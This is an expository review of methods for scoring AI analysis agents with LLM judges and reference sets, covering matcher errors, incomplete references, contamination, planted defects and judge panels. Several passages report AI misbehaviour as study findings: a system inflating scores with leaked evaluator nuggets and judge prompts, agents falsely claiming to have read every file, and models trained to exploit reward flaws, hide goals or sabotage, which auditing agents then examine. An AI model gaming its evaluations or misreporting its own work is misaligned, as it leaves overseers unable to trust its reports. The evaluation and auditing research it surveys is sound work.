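People have to check a matcher's comparisons one by one to learn how often it gets them wrong, because rankings can't show this. In *GRID*, three reviewers checked 378 verdicts by GPT-5.4 mini and agreed with 154 of 191 on precision (80.6%) and 171 of 187 on recall (91.4%).

The two percentages measure agreement on different tasks. For recall, the judge only decides whether a system's output captures a given reference statement. For precision, the judge also has the article, and it accepts a statement if the article supports it or if it matches a reference. The true finding about Friday tickets would therefore pass even though the annotators missed it. But the judge has more to check, which may be why agreement is lower for precision.

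Huang and colleagues also published the error rates behind the agreement figures, which imply the following counts for recall:

| | People found a match | People found no match |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge found a match** | 33 | 9 |
| **Judge found no match** | 7 | 138 |

The judge agreed with people on 91.4% of the 187 items, but its matches were less reliable: people rejected 9 of the 42, or 21.4%. Most references had no match in the output, so a judge that never found a match would have agreed with people on 147 items, or 79%. The judge still did much better than that, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75.

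These mistakes barely changed the total number of matches, because the nine false matches and seven missed ones nearly cancelled out. The judge found 42 matches and people found 40, so recall on this sample would be 22% by the judge's count and 21% by theirs. The judge's errors on precision did not cancel out. It accepted 105 of the 191 statements, while people accepted 116, so it understated precision by about six percentage points.

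These agreement rates may be slightly optimistic. The reviewers marked whether they agreed with each verdict instead of labelling the items independently, which made it easier to go along with the judge. Huang and colleagues had also refined the prompts after looking at pilot results, although they stopped changing them before this check.

The judge in *GRID* made errors in both directions, but a matcher's errors can also fall mostly in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to grade answers to questions about South Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o compared each answer with an official reply from the National Fire Agency and scored it 1 if it was correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to that reply, and 0 otherwise. To check the judge, two of the researchers independently graded GPT-4o's own answers to the questions.

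The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%. People accepted 72% of the answers, so the judge wrongly rejected about 15% of those. Self-preference can't explain this, since GPT-4o was rejecting too many of its own answers.

Chae and colleagues attribute most of these rejections to answers that were more specific than the official reply. In their example, someone asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could do without fire detectors. The official reply was that the ramp might be exempt as a place where outside air flows through, and that the person should consult the local fire station. GPT-4o instead listed all eight kinds of place that the standard exempts. The judge rejected this answer, although people accepted it.

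The judge's verdict is easier to defend than the paper suggests, because the list also covers bathrooms and foundries and the answer never explains which exemption applies to the ramp. Elsewhere, the paper describes the rejected answers as "underspecified", which is nearly the opposite of having extra detail. The study shows that the judge was stricter than these two people, but it is less clear that extra detail was the cause. The judge also graded whole answers, so the error rate may be different for single findings.

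### Why rankings can survive wrong matches

Suppose an agent really covers a share r of the reference set. If the matcher misses a share m of the true matches and wrongly accepts a share f of the rest, the expected measured recall is:

measured recall = r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × f

The counts from *GRID* give m = 7/40 = 17.5% and f = 9/147 = 6.1%. With those error rates, an agent with a true recall of 0.50 would score about 0.44, and one with 0.60 would score about 0.52. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 10 points to just under 8, but the better agent still ranks higher.

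Averaging over many questions helps too. With ten nuggets, one wrong match changes an answer's score by 10 percentage points. Over hundreds of nuggets, random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, leaving only the matcher's general leniency or strictness. The clearest example in the TREC test on retrieval-augmented generation involved labels for document relevance on a five-level scale. The best automatic method gave the same label as people only 34% of the time, yet the ranking of the 46 search systems stayed much the same when several models' labels replaced people's. For the same reason, Upadhyay and colleagues found more scatter when they compared scores on individual questions than when they compared averages.

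Averaging doesn't help if the matcher's error rates differ between agents. Suppose the agent with a true recall of 0.60 writes unusually specific findings, and the matcher misses 30% of its true matches instead of 17.5%. Its measured recall falls to 0.44, level with the weaker agent, and more test questions won't restore its lead. The uneven gains with GPT-4.1, from 3 to 16 points, suggest this is a practical problem. To trust a close ranking, an evaluator would have to check the matcher separately on each agent's findings.

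Evaluators can also run a second matcher and see what changes. As described earlier, *DataSTORM* reports a larger lead over Agent Poirot with one matcher than with another. These are the recall scores behind that comparison, on the InsightBench tables:

| Agent | GPT-4o as matcher | Qwen3-30B as matcher |
|---|---|---|
| DataSTORM | 61.9% | 69.3% |
| Agent Poirot | 47.1% | 49.9% |

Qwen3-30B scored both agents higher, one by 7.4 points and the other by 2.8. DataSTORM came first with both matchers, and its lead of 15 to 19 points is unlikely to depend on the choice of matcher, though a lead of 3 points might. The results don't show which matcher is more accurate, because nobody compared the individual matches with human labels.

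A third matcher failed completely. The researchers first tried Llama 3, the model family that InsightBench had used, but it nearly always returned 7 out of 10, even for findings that clearly didn't match. It had copied that score from the prompt. A matcher that always returns 7 gives every agent a recall of 0.7. The original InsightBench results can't all have this fault, since Sahu and colleagues published individual scores as far apart as 0.18 and 0.81. An evaluator can easily check for this fault by giving the matcher a few pairs that obviously don't match.

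### A reference can mislead a judge

A reference set helps a matcher because the matcher's task is narrow, but the same material can hurt a judge with a broader task. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in summaries of news articles and measured precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Giving the judges the article raised precision, but also giving them a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. For example, if the article had raised precision from 20% to 70%, adding the reference would have lowered it to 29%.

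Judges without the article did little better than guessing, even when they had the reference summary. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with only the summary and 0.565 with neither text. A reference did help, however, on questions with a single correct answer.

This is probably because a news article can be summarized well in many ways. If the reference mentions a company's profits and the summary being graded mentions its layoffs instead, both can be accurate. But a judge may treat the difference as an error, which it usually would be on a question with one correct answer.

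Matching finding by finding avoids part of this problem. Extra findings can't lower recall, so the matcher doesn't need to count them as errors. Precision still penalises true findings missing from the reference set, but the formula makes this penalty explicit. A judge that receives a whole reference summary may apply the same penalty without anyone noticing. *GRID* accepts a statement if either the article or a reference supports it, which removes the penalty for any true finding that the judge can verify in the article.

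### What a system gains from knowing the test

A developer can also deliberately exploit the matcher's errors or the list of nuggets itself. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this could raise scores. They built a system called Crucible that generates its own nuggets for a report, finds sentences in the source documents that address them and assembles those sentences with citations. Auto-ARGUE then scored the reports on 19 requests, using nuggets that people had written without help from a language model.

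In one experiment, Crucible used Auto-ARGUE's prompts to check the citations in its own sentences and dropped the sentences that failed, which raised its citation score by a relative 18% to 20%. A similar filter for nuggets raised the number of nuggets per sentence but generally lowered nugget recall, because it could only remove text.

Such a filter can improve a report and inflate its score at the same time. Suppose half of a system's sentences have proper support, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. It would initially accept 55% of all sentences. After the system removes every sentence the judge rejects, about 82% of the remaining sentences have proper support, up from 50%. But the same judge, if its verdicts are stable, now accepts all of them, including the 18% or so that lack proper support.

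Early results from TREC 2025 fit this pattern. When Auto-ARGUE did the scoring, filtering citations raised Crucible's citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and several versions of the system scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a separate test where people checked the citations, scores for different versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tests used different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the human checks showed differences between versions that the automatic scores no longer showed.

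Knowing the nuggets helped more, raising Crucible's nugget recall by 44% to 59% when it used the evaluators' list in place of its own. With both the list and the prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on nugget recall, nuggets per sentence, relevance and citations. Recall could rise without any matching errors, because the reports did contain more of the listed facts. But the score no longer measured whether the system could work out what mattered on its own. Dietz and colleagues compared two reports on the same topic, one from the basic system and one from a version with the list and the prompts, and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts. They compared only one pair, though, and knew what they were testing.

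Even without a leak, a system can benefit by generating the same questions as the evaluators. On a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible independently produced one of the evaluators' questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. Such overlap is likely to be greater when a language model writes the nuggets, since a system built on the same model may select the same facts as important. InsightEval could have this problem because o3-mini did much of the work on its references, but nobody appears to have tested whether agents based on related models score higher.

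Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping nuggets and prompts secret and running evaluations on platforms where developers submit a system without seeing the test material. InsightBench's references and scoring prompt are public.

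## What happens when the reference set is incomplete or wrong?

Even a perfect matcher can't distinguish a false finding from a true one that no annotator listed, such as the Friday finding in the support-ticket report. Both lower precision in the same way, and Zhu and colleagues' novelty vote can't reliably separate them.

### Why the problem grows as agents improve

Suppose the matcher is perfect, every reference is true and no finding repeats another. Let t be the share of the agent's findings that are true, and a the share of those true findings that the annotators also listed. Then:

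measured precision = t × a

Not counting its repeated printer finding, the support-ticket report makes four claims. Three are true, and two of those three are in the reference set, so measured precision is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5.

The table compares two invented agents. One reports mostly obvious patterns, and the other looks further into the data.

| | Agent that reports obvious patterns | Agent that looks further |
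|---|---|---|
| Findings that are true (t) | 80% | 95% |
| True findings that the annotators listed (a) | 90% | 60% |
| Measured precision | 72% | 57% |
| Unmatched findings that are true | 29% | 88% |

The second agent makes a quarter as many mistakes but gets the lower score. The last row is calculated from the same two numbers as t(1 − a) / (1 − ta). A finding that isn't on the list is probably wrong if it comes from the first agent and probably right if it comes from the second, so the same low precision supports opposite conclusions about the two agents.

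A reference set also has a fixed size. If an agent finds all ten references for a table and adds ten true findings that aren't in the set, its precision falls from 1 to 0.5 and its F1 from 1 to 0.67. A benchmark that worked well for weak agents can therefore start to penalise strong ones.

Wrong references mainly distort recall, as with InsightEval's contradictory claims about David Loo. An agent that makes the same mistake as the annotators gets credit for it.

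### Published research as a reference set

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent against experts' published explanations of six circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that together carry out a task. Most of these components are attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position. The others are MLPs, layers that process each position separately. The experts had identified each circuit's components and grouped them by role.

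| Task for the language model | Model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something (indirect object identification) | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a later year than the one given (Greater-Than) | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Finish a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
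| Recall which object is in a box (entity tracking) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received one component at a time with 20 example prompts. It could look at which words a head attends to and which next words the head's output makes more likely. It could also replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt and see how the model's answer changed. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component before writing a description of the component's role. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions. A simpler one-shot system gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and had it write a description straight away.

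GPT-5 received the description of one component and the list of published roles for that circuit, and picked the role that fitted best. The score was the share of components for which it picked the role the original researchers had assigned. Haklay and colleagues also had GPT-5 match the descriptions of whole groups. For a third measure, which needed no judge, an algorithm paired the agent's groups with the published ones to maximize their overlap, then counted the share of components in the matching group.

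Both systems came reasonably close to the experts, though neither matched them consistently. The procedure raises the score of a weak description, because the judge has to choose one of the published roles. In the Greater-Than circuit, which has two roles, a random choice would be right about half the time. The one-shot system did about as well as the agent, even though only the agent could design follow-up experiments and revise its hypotheses. Haklay and colleagues regard this ability as an important advantage, but the score doesn't measure it because it is based only on the final explanation.

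The researchers then examined cases where the agent and the experts disagreed. One head in Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers ran the head on 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

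The label could still be partly right despite this figure. The original researchers described the head's role in one particular kind of sentence, while the new test used ordinary text. And a head that picks out the previous token 42% of the time, from all the earlier tokens available, clearly favours it. But one short label can't describe such a head well, and an agent that accurately reported the mixed behaviour could lose credit.

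The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. The published analysis labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. They checked whether the head attended to the correct object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing its output made the correct answer more likely, which would mean the head had been hindering that answer. Some heads did not behave like value fetchers. The published grouping also lists one head under three of the four roles, so the reference set allows more than one answer for that head.

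### References the model already knows

An agent can also match a published finding because it remembers the paper. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, without web access or any experimental results, what it knew about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. The excerpt they published from its answer lists 16 of the circuit's 18 heads by layer and number, with the correct role for each. The agent's instructions name the head it is studying, so it could have recalled the role from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled some of the heads and their roles. If a description mentions the head's number, such a judge could match it to the published role while ignoring the rest of the description.

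This wasn't obvious from the agent's ordinary output. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions used different terms from the paper's, and it got some heads wrong.

Informed guessing is even harder to rule out. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said in every run that it didn't know the research, but it often then outlined a mechanism much like the published one. Circuit research has produced only a few well-known mechanisms, so a model familiar with the field can make a good guess without running an experiment.

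To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Both systems did much worse once α rose above 0.7. Memory alone can't explain their performance, because a system relying only on memory would have scored the same at any α. Below 0.7, scores barely changed. Claude may have recognised the real pattern through the noise, filled the gaps from memory, or done some of both, with weak evidence being enough to prompt a memorised answer. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

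This contamination involved no cheating, because the references were public research that the model had learned in training. In the leaks that Dietz and colleagues studied, by contrast, a developer gave the system the evaluators' nuggets.

### Checking a grouping without a reference

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no expert explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's behaviour. For each pair of heads, they separately swapped the weights that determine which tokens the heads attend to and the weights that determine what they output. After each swap, they measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. The distance between two heads is the average of the two changes over 40 examples.

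A standard measure called the silhouette score then grades a whole grouping. For a single head, it is:

silhouette = (b − w) / max(b, w)

Here w is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The average over all heads is close to 1 if each group is tight and well separated, and negative if heads tend to be closer to some other group than to their own.

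| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (mean) | One-shot groups (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Greater-Than is missing, presumably because the test covers only attention heads and all the heads in that circuit share one role.

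Every set of groups did better than random groups, and the published groups usually did best. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published groups (Kendall's τ from 0.32 to 0.74). In Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship (τ = 0.03). Four of the seven published groups in that circuit contain only one head, so there are no heads to swap within them.

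The test can show that an agent grouped components that are interchangeable on these prompts, but not that it described them correctly. If the agent exchanged the descriptions of two groups, every silhouette score would stay the same. Two heads might also do the same job in different internal formats, so swapping them would break the model even though the agent was right to group them. The agent could also produce a good grouping from memory. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, which seems fair. Its main strength is that the evidence comes from the model under study.

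### When people know more than the agent can check

A human reference can be correct and still be the wrong standard for an agent if the human had information the agent lacked. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built an agent to answer customers' questions about a company's referral programme. They had thousands of past replies from human operators that could serve as references, but the operators could see customer records that the agent couldn't.

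A checking agent based on GPT-5.2 split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared each one with the company's documents and the customer data available to the support agent. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. Only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims or questions. About half of the unsupported claims involved missing or incomplete customer data, and the rest involved gaps in the documents or in the rules for handling requests.

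Most of these claims were probably true. Operator mistakes affected at most about 5% of the examples the researchers reviewed by hand. On 100 examples, the checking agent caught 90% of the real gaps in the evidence, but only 66% of its flags were correct. If those rates held for all 8,680 claims, the real share without full support would be closer to 19% than 25%.

Stoianov and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its answers receive. One part of the score was coverage, the share of the operator's claims that the answer reproduced. The other was precision, which they defined as the share of the agent's claims that its own retrieved evidence supported. The table shows how the choice of score changed the trained agent. One judge flagged an answer as a hallucination if it contained unsupported or distorted claims or broke response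 rules. A second judge checked whether the answer addressed the customer's need.

| Score used in training | Answers flagged for hallucinations | Responses that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| F1 with all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| F1 with verified claims only | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Removing the unverified claims from the references reduced hallucinations by 6.6 percentage points, presumably because the agent was no longer rewarded for repeating facts it could not check. It also made the agent somewhat less helpful. With verified references, the agent still hallucinated when the score measured only coverage, because unsupported claims did not lower the score.

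As in *GRID*, a claim that isn't in the references can still count towards precision if the evidence supports it. The final formula also gave a fully supported answer some credit even if it covered none of the operator's claims. With the other parts of the score unchanged, switching from F1 to this formula cut the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. An evaluator who adopts this approach still needs a judge that can check claims against evidence, and that judge will make some errors.

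Close resemblance to a human answer was also a poor guide to how well an agent worked in practice. One version of the agent had learned to follow templates based on operators' replies. A judge calibrated against human annotations preferred its use of the templates to the final version's in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But in a trial with real customers, the template version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version. A closed conversation doesn't always mean a solved problem, but expert reviewers also found a lower rate of critical errors in the final version's conversations (0.9%) than in the template version's (2.8%).

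### Pooling every system's findings

An evaluator can build the reference set from the findings of all the systems under test instead of relying on annotators. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) did this at the data company Scale AI in *Insights Generator*. Their system of the same name reads hundreds of traces of an agent's work and reports recurring failures. Some subagents propose patterns from a sample of traces, and others test each pattern on the wider collection.

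The researchers compared it with four other systems on three collections of traces, from spreadsheet tasks, expert-level exam questions and long professional tasks. Nobody had a list of the true patterns in these traces, so Claude Opus 4.6 pooled the findings from all the systems' reports and merged those that described the same behaviour. This produced 50 references for each of the first two collections and 35 for the third. Coverage was the share of these references for which a report cited at least one of the relevant traces. In a separate test without references, the judge read two reports and picked the one more useful for fixing the agent.

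| System | Coverage, spreadsheet tasks | Win rate, spreadsheet tasks | Coverage, professional tasks | Win rate, professional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator | 87% | 70.3% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Claude Code with subagents | 93% | 61.5% | 97% | 77.8% |
| Trace2Skill-style system | 96% | 54.7% | 97% | 61.1% |
| Recursive language model | 89% | 12.5% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Single Claude Code agent | 65% | 16.7% | 97% | 0.0% |

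Manglik and colleagues left coverage out of their main results table because the references came from the systems they were grading, so coverage was not an independent measure. As a result, the table does not show that Insights Generator trailed three competitors on coverage in spreadsheet tasks, but the reason for the omission is sound, and they report the coverage figures in the appendix.

Pooling would recover the Friday finding, since any system that reported it would add it to the references. But pooling would also add the false network finding, so the system that made the mistake would get credit for it and the others would lose credit for leaving it out. A model checked findings from the first two collections against up to three of the traces each finding cited, and judged about 18% of the findings to be less than fully supported.

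The coverage measure was also very lenient. Insights Generator contributed findings to only 12 of the 50 spreadsheet references, yet its coverage was 87%. A report could earn credit for citing the right trace even if it described a different problem in that trace. This may be how the single Claude Code agent covered 97% of the references for professional tasks but lost every comparison.

The main table still depends on the pool, even with coverage removed. It includes scores from 0 to 3 for how well each report explained the pooled patterns, how specific it was and how useful its suggestions were. Insights Generator had the highest average when Opus 4.6 was the judge. When GPT-5.4 built its own pool and did the scoring, the Trace2Skill-style system scored higher on the first two collections, 1.25 to 1.17.

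The two judges agreed much better on the pairwise comparisons, which don't use the pool. The rank correlation between their orderings of ten systems and variants was 0.99 on spreadsheet tasks, 0.95 on exam questions and 0.77 on professional tasks. Since every system in the main comparison ran on Opus 4.6, this is evidence that the order didn't depend on using a judge from the same model family.

The researchers removed findings that the checking model had rated unsupported from four Insights Generator reports, then had both judges compare the filtered reports with other systems' reports again. Every report did worse. One lost two of its nine findings, and its win rate fell from 42.5% to 20.0%. When the judges compared filtered and unfiltered versions directly, they preferred the unfiltered one in 13 of 16 rounds. The filter may have removed some true findings, but the pattern suggests that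 both judges gave credit for the number of findings even when some had no support.

Information retrieval has had a related problem for decades. Assessors can't read millions of documents, so at TREC they traditionally read only a pool of the documents that the participating systems ranked highest. The scoring usually counts everything outside the pool as irrelevant. A new system that finds a relevant document nobody else found can therefore lose credit, just as an agent does for a true finding that isn't on the reference list. A reference list built by pooling systems' findings has the same bias against systems tested later.

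TREC's assessors read the pooled documents and decide which are relevant, so the pool only determines which candidates they consider. In Scale AI's version, by contrast, a finding became a reference because a system had reported it, and no person checked whether it was true. Retrieval researchers also test how much a pool favours its contributors by removing the documents that only one system found and rescoring that system. An evaluator could do the same with pooled findings.

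### Measuring what a report makes possible

Manglik and colleagues' main test used no references. They gave 12 professional software engineers a report on a spreadsheet agent and 90 minutes to improve the agent's code and instructions. Six received a report from Insights Generator and six one from Claude Code with subagents, and none of them knew which system had written their report. The researchers then ran the revised agents on 100 new tasks.

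The original agent solved 27.0% of the tasks. The agents solved an average of 57.4% after engineers used the Insights Generator report and 43.2% after engineers used the other report, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016).

Neither gain can be credited to the report alone, because no group of engineers worked without one. In a related test, an AI programmer replaced the engineers, and the share of spreadsheet tasks solved rose from 41–44% to 78% without a report and to 84% with reports from Insights Generator. The 14.2-point gap between the two groups of engineers is better evidence of what the reports contributed. On the professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, the gap was only 2.1 points (p = 0.053). Everyone in a group read the same report, so the study compares two particular reports and is weaker evidence of how the systems would do on average.

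The outcome test revealed a difference that expert ratings missed. Twelve experts rated every finding in one report from each system on correctness, depth, evidence and usefulness. The averages were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and individual raters agreed very little with each other. But an improved agent doesn't show which findings were true, because engineers may ignore a false finding and a true one may not suggest any repair. The method also needs a task where people can act on the report and soon measure the result.

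### Planting something to find

Evaluators can plant patterns in the data themselves instead of relying on what annotators discover. For example, they could edit the support-ticket table so that one office's tickets stay open twice as long, then check whether the agent finds the difference. Sahu and colleagues built trends into InsightBench's tables this way, and REFLECT applies the same idea to testing judges by inserting errors.

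Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted 15 defects, which they call needles, in five large sets of files, three of code and two of documents. In one set, a billing service stored and returned full payment-card numbers. The agents had to review the files and write a short report. Before the experiment, the researchers recorded every line an agent would need to read to identify each defect.

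The researchers also checked the references more carefully than most benchmarks do. A model had to report each defect when shown only the relevant files, and stop reporting it once the researchers repaired it. If the evidence was spread over several files, the model also had to miss the defect when any one of them was absent, which confirms that an agent can't identify the defect from part of the evidence.

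Across 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents reported a needle 83.2% of the time when they had read all the recorded lines, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The 1.8% rate suggests that guessing and overly generous matching had little effect on the results. Because Smyth and colleagues knew what was in the files and what each agent had read, they could distinguish defects an agent never saw from those it saw but failed to report.

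Some of those failures resemble the memory problem in circuit research. In tests where a model received a single file with a faulty mathematical proof, some runs restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. The model seems to have reconstructed the familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, although the researchers treat this as an interpretation.

Planted references can also show whether a report's claims about its own thoroughness are reliable. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the planted references. Those that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2%. Those that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, though a reader would know to be cautious with their reports.

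Anthropic has used the same approach on whole models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that investigate a language model for hidden goals and other worrying behaviour. In one test, the agent investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. According to a summary of the paper, the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts on its own and 42% when the researchers combined the results of several investigations. The researchers could calculate these rates only because they already knew the right answer. Otherwise, they might have counted a confident but wrong report as a success.

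*AuditBench* (2026) extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Anthropic reports that the models don't confess to it when asked. The benchmark compares 13 sets of investigation tools. Some tools find relevant evidence but still don't help the agent reach the right conclusion.

These tests mostly measure recall. If an agent finds the planted behaviour and reports four other concerns, the reference can't be used to judge those four. The same is true of any extra defects in Smyth and colleagues' files. To measure false alarms, an evaluator also needs cases with nothing planted.

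In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, and correctly identified all five. That is a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, but the sample was tiny. An auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a 25% chance of clearing both.

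Planted cases also leave out problems that nobody thought to plant. The three saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. Smyth and colleagues kept only defects that a model could find when shown the right files, which excludes anything too subtle for that model. Planted problems tend to have a single known cause, while a real pattern in a ticket table may be weak, have several causes or hold for only part of the year. A high score on planted cases therefore shows that an agent can find the kinds of problems its evaluators already understand, but it may overestimate how well the agent will find other kinds.

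Publishing the cases may also let future models learn the answers, as Claude learned the indirect-object circuit. Smyth and colleagues therefore keep their files and list of defects private and plan to share them only with approved researchers. This protects the test but prevents most readers from checking the references for mistakes.

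## Do several judges do better than one?

No reference set lists every true finding, so evaluators still need judges for claims like the one about Friday tickets. A single judge misses many wrong claims and is biased. A panel can do better, but only if its members make different mistakes and the rule for combining their verdicts suits those mistakes.

### Ways to combine judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed an early panel of judges, the Panel of LLM Evaluators, in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets, according to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

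The simplest way to combine several judges is to have each rate the report separately and average their scores, so ratings of 6, 7 and 9 for the support-ticket report become 7.3. Averaging reduces random variation and the effect of any preference that only one judge has. If one of three judges adds 1.5 points to reports from its own model family, the average rises by only 0.5. Averaging does not reduce a preference that all the judges share. If all three add 0.8 points for markdown, the average also rises by 0.8.

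In a majority vote, each judge marks a finding as correct or wrong and the panel adopts the more common verdict, as in InsightEval's two-of-three vote. In a minority veto, the panel rejects a finding if at least n judges mark it wrong, where n is less than half the panel. With n = 1, any judge can reject a finding alone. Taking the lowest score applies the same idea to ratings, so scores of 6, 7 and 9 become 6.

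An evaluator can also give each judge one criterion, as Google's guidance suggests. One judge might check the numbers against the ticket table while another assesses whether the findings serve the user's goal. This limits the halo effect but provides no second opinion on any criterion, so if the judge checking the numbers misses the false network claim, no other judge is assigned to catch it.

In a debate, the judges first give independent verdicts. They then read each other's verdicts and reasons and answer again, for one or more rounds, before a vote or a moderator decides the result. A meta-judge instead reads the independent verdicts, without any discussion among the judges, and either picks one or writes its own.

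### What the voting rule changes

Suppose each of three judges misses a wrong finding 60% of the time and flags a correct one 10% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake says nothing about whether the others will make it too. A majority vote misses a wrong finding when at least two judges miss it:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

If any judge can veto a finding, the panel accepts a wrong one only when all three judges accept it, which happens 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. But the panel rejects a correct finding whenever at least one judge wrongly vetoes it, which happens 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 100 findings, 10 of them wrong.

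| Rule | Wrong findings missed | Correct findings flagged | Findings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 10% | 13 | 31% |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 6 | 58% |
| Veto by any of three | 21.6% | 27.1% | 32 | 24% |

The majority catches fewer errors than one judge because these judges usually approve wrong findings, and voting amplifies that tendency. With nine such judges, a majority would miss 73% of errors. The Condorcet jury theorem, often cited in support of panels, predicts better decisions from larger groups only if each voter is right more than half the time.

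The better rule depends on what happens to a flagged finding. If a person rechecks it, the veto's 24 false alarms take some of that person's time. If the agent automatically loses credit for it, the false alarms make the agent's grade badly wrong.

All of this assumes independence. If the three judges always err together, every rule misses 60% of the wrong findings and flags 10% of the correct ones, and the evaluator pays three times for one opinion. For two judges, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the cases in between. If the judges miss wrong claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then:

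share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. If each judge misses 60%, they jointly miss 36% when ρ is 0, 48% when it is 0.5, and 60% when it is 1.

### Fourteen judges of feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues tested these rules on judges with very low error-detection rates. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the 366 faulty programs, and each model also judged all of the feedback. Each judge received the assignment, the student's code, the test results, a corrected program and the feedback. It had to list the student's mistakes, compare the two programs, and mark each line of feedback as valid or invalid with a short explanation. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models.

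Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected the largest share of the valid feedback, 16.2%. The newest judges date from 2025, so current models may do better.

The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six labelled models. A majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after the researchers repaired many of the verdicts that were in an unusable format. The best rule was a veto by any four of the 14 judges, which had a largest error of 2.8 points. They needed human labels to find that four worked best.

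The panel's estimate of the model's overall quality can be close even when the panel misses most of the bad feedback. The veto approved 95.5% of the valid items and caught 30.9% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, it would wrongly approve about 52 and wrongly reject about 42. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so the panel would put the valid share at 93.5% when it is really 92.5%.

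The results also show how far these judges were from being independent. The middle column below assumes 14 independent judges that each catch 25% of invalid items.

| Judges needed to reject an item | Invalid items caught if judges were independent | Invalid items caught in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 98% | about 74% |
| Any four | 48% | 31% |
| Majority | 4% | 19% |
| All 14 | almost 0% | 2% |

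Shared errors hurt the vetoes, since about a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge. But they helped the majority vote, because some mistakes in the study were obvious enough for most judges to notice. If judges this weak had erred independently, seven would hardly ever have objected to the same item.

**Correcting for the judges' bias.** Jain and colleagues then replaced voting with a regression, which estimates how reliable each judge is and corrects for it. Suppose a share g of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge approves a share v⁺ of valid items and catches a share v⁻ of invalid ones. The judge's overall approval rate should be:

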